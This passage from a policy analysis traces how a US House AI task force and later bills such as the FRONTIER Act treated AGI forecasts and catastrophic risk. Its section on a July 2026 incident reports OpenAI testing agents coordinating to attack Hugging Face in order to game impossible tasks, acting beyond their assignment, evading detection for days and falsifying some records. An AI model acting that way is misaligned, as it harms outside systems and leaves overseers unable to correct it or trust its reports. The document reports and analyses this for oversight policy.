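| Toner, describing company staff | September 2024 | AI roughly as smart as a human | 10 to 20 years; for some, 1 to 3 |
| Saunders | September 2024 | AGI by OpenAI's definition | As little as 3 years |
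| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", or longer |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026, or much later |

Legislators had good reasons to be wary of all these estimates, which were about different things. The companies were raising billions of dollars from investors who wanted to hear that AGI was close, and people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work for them. Toner acknowledged that policymakers often dismissed such talk as marketing, but she said the companies' own scientists and engineers took the goal entirely seriously. She had left OpenAI's board after a public conflict with Altman, so she had no obvious motive to advertise his company.

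The survey's respondents had less commercial interest in their forecasts, but their answers depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues found that the date for an even chance of automation was 2047 when they asked about every task and 2116 when they asked about every occupation. Their previous survey, only a year earlier, had put the date for tasks at 2060. Congress can't determine when to act from forecasts that vary this much.

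They are still a reason for Congress not to rely on a late date. Even the cautious survey gave a one in ten chance by 2027, little more than two years after the Task Force reported. Toner told the senators that there was no good neutral way to choose between the disagreeing experts, and that human-level AI within a decade or two was likely enough to justify preparing now. She said companies often argued that it was too early to regulate because the science of safety was young, but that this had not stopped them from building more capable systems.

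The members almost certainly knew about this debate. Toner had spoken to them, and Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, cited the Senate hearing in an October 2024 TIME article arguing that AGI needed immediate attention. Yet the Task Force's report seems to give no estimate of when AGI might arrive, not even a range with a warning about its reliability.

### Forecasts of electricity

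The members did quote forecasts on other subjects. In their energy chapter they used projections to 2030 and 2034, including an estimate that data centres would use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity by 2030. They also mentioned there that a new model takes about six months, presumably to show how much faster AI moves than the power grid.

The Task Force quoted electricity forecasts, although energy experts disagree about them. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) describes the estimates as "all over the map". The gap between the lowest and highest forecasts for 2030 is larger than the current electricity demand of California and Florida combined.

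The forecasts have not been especially accurate either. The Task Force quoted one for 2030. Three days after it reported, a team led by Arman Shehabi, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who had spoken to its members, published a new forecast backed by the Department of Energy, in which data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028. The laboratory's 2025 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030, with a central figure of 11.8%. The bottom of that range is above the top of the one the Task Force quoted.

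A better explanation is that energy forecasters can count things. The laboratory starts with planned purchases of computing equipment, then estimates how much power each device uses and how much electricity the cooling needs. A critic can check each step, and by 2030 anyone will be able to compare the forecast with electricity records. Nobody has a similar unit for measuring progress towards AGI, and people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived even after it has.

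Utilities also need electricity forecasts to make decisions. They have to order equipment and plan power lines years in advance, so they use the best available guess, and the energy committees in Congress are used to this. But no agency was responsible for preparing for AGI, and no committee would have asked the task force's members when it would arrive.

Politics probably mattered too. Both parties can accept a forecast that the country needs more electricity, but a date for AGI would have raised the awkward question of what Congress should do before then.

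These reasons explain why the members gave no single date, but not why they left the subject out. They could have printed the range of expert opinion and briefly described its weaknesses, roughly as they did with the electricity forecasts. Those forecasts already depended on what AI companies expected, since companies order expensive chips largely because they think more computing will produce more capable models. By using the forecasts, the members accepted the companies' spending plans as evidence but left out the beliefs behind them.

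To keep forecasts from going out of date, Shehabi's team recommended repeating their study every year or two to track the trend, according to The Star's *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024). The Task Force could have asked the AI Safety Institute for a similar regular report on what the leading models could do. This would have required no agreement about AGI and would have given Congress a trend to look at in a few years.

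### How fast the tasks got longer

In March 2025, three months after the Task Force finished, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published such a trend, based on its first measurements of what it calls a model's *time horizon*. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, record how long skilled people take to do them, and run a model on the same tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and on more of the shorter ones.

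| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Two months later METR corrected the values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall growth. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

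In the January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months. At the 196-day rate, the tasks that a model can do become about 13 times longer during one two-year Congress. If the horizon doubles every four months, they become 64 times longer.

A long time horizon does not make a system AGI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the answer, while much professional work has neither, and a model that fails half the time needs someone to check its results. The measurements do not directly show whether a system will follow instructions, although a model that can work alone for many hours has more opportunity to do something its operators did not want.

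METR's experience partly supports the argument for waiting, since it shows that outsiders can measure progress and publish a warning. But by May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. The measure began to fail just as models became capable of long unsupervised work. The measure also depends on a nonprofit with no legal right to test a company's models.

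### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 still disagree about as widely as they did when the Task Force met. Among those who expect fast progress, Jack Clark estimated in May that the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement was about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both statements come from people who sell AI, and OpenAI's is a target, which is weaker evidence than a forecast.

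*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported much later dates. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. They also use a demanding definition, under which an AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

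The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to give the late dates less weight, though a model can do very well on benchmarks and still be far from replacing a good lawyer.

The clearest case of loss of control so far happened in 2026, with systems that almost nobody claimed were AGI. So even if AGI does not arrive until 2050, Obernolte was not necessarily right that Congress had time to wait.

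### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's systems.

Three outside researchers later reviewed what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged between 8 and 13 July. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They wanted to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

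The reviewers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they examined. This matters for any plan that relies on people noticing trouble, because investigators use these records to find out what happened.

OpenAI did not catch the attack while it was happening. The agents began it on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report. Many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July, when their test runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues could not say why so many stopped then.

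Whether this counts as loss of control depends on which part of the definition one stresses. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, and nobody corrected them for several days. But OpenAI could have ended the test runs if it had known what was happening, and the agents did not continue afterwards. It was a serious failure of supervision, but much less serious than an AI system that people cannot switch off.

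Part of the explanation is probably that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and they hacked the wrong target. This is not very reassuring, because the loss-of-control argument never depended on malice, and hundreds of agents pursued a goal in ways their operators would have forbidden.

### What the warning showed about waiting

Supporters of the incremental approach can fairly claim that part of their prediction came true. A vivid warning came before a catastrophe, and nobody appears to have been killed or injured. In 2023 Obernolte had asked what people were afraid might happen, and Congress now had a partial answer with dates, numbers and a named victim. A law written in 2024 might have focused on the wrong thing, since few people were then discussing agents that would organise themselves during a test.

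The warning did not come through any channel the Task Force had recommended. Its members had asked Congress to monitor the risks of open models, but these agents ran on OpenAI's own models, at least one of which was for internal use only. The advice to support evaluation standards would not have revealed the attack either, because the attack happened during an evaluation. The public learned of the break-in from the victim, and OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The victim was a technology company whose staff could recognise an intrusion, but a small hospital might not have noticed one.

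OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review. It invited the reviewers in for a total of six days, chose the dates they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their account. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had withheld nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted, and praised its willingness to share more than a thousand records. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also admitted that they knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting researchers in.

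The review left out some incidents during training that came before the attack and that OpenAI had described elsewhere. If they were a milder form of the same problem, then OpenAI received the gradual warning that proponents of waiting expect and still did not prevent the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether they were, because OpenAI had set the review's scope to begin on 26 June.

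Ajeya Cotra, one of the three reviewers, gave her personal opinion on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. She may be too pessimistic, but a later system could be better at hiding what it does, and people could then learn very little from the absence of another incident.

METR wanted outside investigators to be able to do more after an incident of this kind. They should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether a particular stage of training caused the behaviour, The Decoder reported. They should also check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested publishing the basic facts sooner. If a new model takes six months, a company could be well into building the next one before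 the investigators finished.

In her 2024 testimony, Toner had asked for a law requiring developers to disclose real-world incidents and how they used their most advanced models internally. She also wanted Congress to write existing plans for federal reporting rules into law, and to prepare stronger oversight that the government could bring in quickly if AI advanced quickly. A disclosure law would not have helped OpenAI notice its agents sooner, but it would have required the company to tell the government about the attack, and possibly about the earlier incidents in training, rather than leaving the decision to its executives.

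## What Task Force members did in legislation, 2024 to 2026

The Task Force could not introduce a bill as a group, so it relied on individual members to pursue its recommendations after they returned to their committees. In July 2026, Republican members Jay Obernolte, the chairman, and Scott Franklin sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk that goes well beyond the 2024 report. By the start of December 2026, Congress did not appear to have passed that bill or any other law aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from AI.

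### The institute and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress still had not established it in law, so a later administration could close it without an act of Congress.

Obernolte was still trying to change this in November 2026. He hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The bill it described would establish CAISI by law within the Commerce Department and provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Obernolte and his colleagues had asked for $10 million in early 2024. The catastrophic-risk bill he introduced in July has no clause on CAISI, so the newspaper was probably describing another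 part of the same package.

The Task Force had recommended a study of existing rules before Congress decided whether to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress instead put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A senator who wanted a single national standard could still have objected to the moratorium because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, so the vote doesn't show that nearly every senator opposed preemption in principle.

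Trump then tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a group of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

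The White House also opposed at least one state bill on frontier models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had proposed that the largest developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state house committee without dissent but died in the senate. Five months later Obernolte proposed several similar duties in Congress. That is consistent with the White House objecting to states making the rules, although the word "unfixable" suggests that it may have disliked the rules too.

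### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had not served on the Task Force, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Legislators publish such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. It covered federal research, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programmes and safety rules for the most powerful models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main safety provisions as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and review by independent verification organisations.

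In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years, or longer if Congress extended it. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group complained that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping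 preemption.

As one bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up, so the sponsors divided most of it into 11 smaller bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. This was close to the Task Force's advice to legislate in increments through the existing committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports Obernolte's statement that the 11 bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but also suggests that some of them went to other committees. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

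The safety rules became a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Franklin, the Republican Erin Houchin, and the Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. Two years earlier Peters had signed the letter that criticised California's SB 1047 for focusing on "hypothetical existential risks". The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

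### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill begins by defining the harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve one of three things:

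- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The bill's central definition includes loss of control, which the Task Force had left off its list of subjects for future work.

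Obernolte and his co-sponsors kept the report's idea of marginal risk but made it stricter. The definition excludes information that anyone can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", which roughly means a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available. This largely avoids the weakness in NTIA's 2024 definition, which compared each new open model with those already released. The wording is still somewhat ambiguous, because a court might decide that help from a free model is "publicly available".

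The duties increase with the size of the company, measured by its revenue and spending over the previous three years. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
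| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register with the Commerce Department; publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; send regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which must report at least every six months |

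The annual auditor would check whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass. The licensed verifier would judge whether the plan is good enough, and would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

The verifier must judge a company's precautions adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure that federal transport officials use, the loss is $13 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in 500, the loss is $26 billion and the model fails. The standard is difficult to apply because no existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, and the bill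 gives no method for comparing deaths with commercial gains.

The verifier's independence matters a great deal because the standard leaves so much to judgement. The developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay for it, as companies do with their financial auditors. The bill includes some safeguards. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license verifiers, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licence of a verifier whose failures let unsafe models through. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, which would help attract firms to the work but remove one reason for them to be careful.

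The most important new power would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last at most 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making new findings. In an emergency, the Secretary could skip advance notice. A company that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would protect developers from improvised action by a hostile administration, but it would also leave the decision with one cabinet member whom the president can dismiss.

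This comes fairly close to an emergency brake without a permit system. The emergency power has no waiting period, but the duties would take effect gradually. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have had until the end of June to write the main rules, and the large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their plans. The very large companies might not have needed a verifier until mid-2028 or later.

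One of three noticeable gaps in the bill is its threshold of 10^26 operations, the same number Biden's order used. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. A model trained below the threshold would not be subject to the federal duties even if it had dangerous biological capabilities, and officials could not change that without a new law.

The bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections, which may have gone into one of the other bills. It has no specific rules on containment, meaning the barriers that keep a model inside a test. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Subramanyam wanted to add such rules after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he hoped a committee would amend and vote on the bill in September. No committee seems to have done so.

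### The report and the bill compared

| Point | Task Force report, December 2024 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | No definition; "theoretical safety concerns"; advanced AI cyberattacks "largely speculative" | Defined by deaths, injuries or damage from weapons help, unsupervised attacks and crimes, or a model evading control |
| Who regulates | Existing agencies, each in its own field | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with emergency powers for the Secretary |
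| Developer duties | None recommended for frontier models; support for evaluation standards | Public reports, risk plans, incident reporting, audits and, for the largest companies, licensed verifiers |
| Open models | No reason to restrict them; continue monitoring | No ban or separate regime; publishing a model's weights can trigger a new public risk report |
| State law | Study existing rules before deciding | States may not add duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting; no time limit |

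The two documents are most similar on open models. A company could still publish a frontier model's weights after assessing and disclosing the risks. The Secretary could order the company to stop distributing the weights but could not recall existing copies. For an open model, the assessment before release therefore matters more than the emergency power.

Obernolte's biggest departure from his 2024 statements was on the choice of regulator. He had criticised countries that created new bureaucracies and universal licensing. The bill creates a new office, though inside an existing department, and it licenses verifiers, not models. A large developer would have to register and pay a fee to legally train or run a frontier model, but the bill gives officials no general power to refuse a registration. Obernolte could reasonably say that this is not the licensing he opposed.

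### Who opposes the preemption of state law

The bill's limit on state law is narrower than the June draft's. It covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the people and companies who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the rules. The limit targets three state laws on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

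The change won over some critics. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had worried about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". However, the new bill's limit on states has no expiry date, while the draft's would have lapsed after three years.

Most recorded opposition was to the June draft. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the draft's three-year freeze in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A ceiling, unlike a floor, stops states from going further than the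 federal rule.

Fiefia, the Utah legislator, was still criticising the three-year freeze at a panel on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By then the leading bill no longer included the freeze, but it did include a permanent limit, which should worry him more. But he also thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly the division of labour the FRONTIER Act proposes. His own Utah bill, which he planned to bring back, might not survive that Act.

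Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on the same panel that companies need uniform national rules and that conflicting state rules hurt small firms most. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but the FRONTIER Act would affect only the few state laws aimed at catastrophic risk, which mostly bind companies with large legal teams. The association was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan's office published on 28 July.

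It is unclear whether the bill would let states regulate small AI models for catastrophic risk. Its section on state law covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, with no minimum size, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. If a state wanted to require audits of a small biological design tool, a court would have to decide whether the federal law forbade this. If so, the tool would fall outside both federal and state rules on catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom warned of much the same danger from small specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

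### The letter of 15 September

By September the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were running out of time. On 15 September ten House members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the two leaders who had created the Task Force. Six of the ten had served on it: Obernolte, Lieu, Beyer, Franklin, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. The others were Trahan, Gabe Amo, Brian Fitzpatrick and Veronica Escobar. The ten asked for urgent legislation in response to recent incidents, writing that Congress could "respond swiftly and effectively to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

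They were particularly critical of the companies' own testing. They wrote that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". This goes further than the 2024 report, which supported evaluation standards but did not ask Congress to require companies to disclose anything to the government about frontier models. The six former members also dropped Obernolte's earlier assurance that the country had "some runway". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes the ten as writing, "The Congress may not receive another warning shot."

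Neither Johnson nor Trump seems to have answered the letter publicly. The day before the letter, Trump had posted on social media that fears about AI were a "hoax". On 16 September, 107 Democrats, including Sam Liccardo of California, asked Johnson to cancel the House's recess for the midterm elections and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson cancelled the votes planned for Thursday 17 September, so the recess began a day early.

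Johnson's decision does not prove that he opposed the FRONTIER Act, since Speakers routinely send members home to campaign and the bill had not had a hearing. But the letter's signers had also pointed to dozens of bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved, and Johnson could have scheduled votes on some of those. With Trump calling the fears a hoax, a Republican Speaker had little to gain from holding such votes seven weeks before an election.

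### After the election

Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. The hearing does not appear to have taken place by 1 December, and the bill had not reached the floor.

The election changed the negotiations, as Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, but not the full text. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models, widen incident reporting, and replace the limit on state law with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

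Incident reporting shows how the two versions differ. The July bill gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If a state required a report within 24 hours, the July bill would override that requirement and Trahan's outline would keep it. Both would override a state law that allowed 15 days, as Fiefia proposed in Utah. State laws that are stricter on reporting but weaker on audits would be harder to judge, because someone would have to decide whether they were more protective overall.

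Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must start again. Obernolte has a reason to hurry because he will be in the minority after that date, while Trahan has a reason to wait because she can expect a friendlier House. But a Democratic bill without Republican support would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto, so Trahan would probably lose something by abandoning Obernolte.

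Beyer became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of more than two dozen members from both parties. Besides helping to write bills, the group plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and brief Congress on them. Obernolte, Beyer and fellow Task Force member Bill Foster co-sponsored a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until legislators cut its funding in the 1990s. The new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, but the bill did not include a budget for it.

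The select committee on AI that Bera and Obernolte had wanted was possible again. Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker in January, had declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, as Dan Rostenkowski had done with task forces 35 years earlier.

### New evidence or changed minds

None of the former Task Force members who sponsored the bill has publicly described it as a change of mind. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte said that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". He said the bill would protect against catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and help keep the United States in the lead. Franklin stressed that it would cover only a handful of companies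 and spare start-ups. Neither mentioned the 2024 report in these statements.

Some members did not have to change their views much. Before the Task Force first met, Franklin and Beyer had wanted it to spend time on existential risk, and Lieu had signed the statement on extinction. Jacobs had thought the largest risk was distracting people from harms already occurring, but she could sign the September letter without giving up that view because the attack on Hugging Face was a harm that had already occurred.

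Obernolte is the hardest case. Much of the bill follows principles he had defended for years. He had wanted legislators to agree on harms before writing rules, and the bill starts with a list of harms. He had worried about two-person garage startups, and the bill's heaviest duties begin at $10 billion of spending. Frontier models also meet the Task Force's test for novelty, since no existing agency covered them. By 2026, the evidence that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks was far stronger than when he signed the report.

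However, the new evidence can't be the whole explanation, because he and Trahan published their draft, which included incident reporting and independent verification, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April is the more likely cause. Bullock credits the model's hacking ability with a remarkable shift in the Washington debate. A cyberattack also doesn't by itself explain why the bill covers models that evade their developers' control, a danger that the report barely mentioned and Obernolte once dismissed as something from films.

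State laws had also changed Obernolte's options. When the Task Force reported, Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, and a member who disliked rules for frontier models could avoid them by doing nothing. By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety laws, so inaction would leave several sets of rules in place. A legislator could now prefer a single federal law even if his estimate of the danger had not changed. In the same statement, Obernolte's office listed preventing a patchwork of state regulations among the bill's purposes.

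Trahan's revision may help separate these motives, because it keeps the federal safety rules but gives up the uniform national standard. If Obernolte supports it, that would be good evidence that he now cares about the safety rules for their own sake. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because her version also adds duties he might oppose for other reasons.
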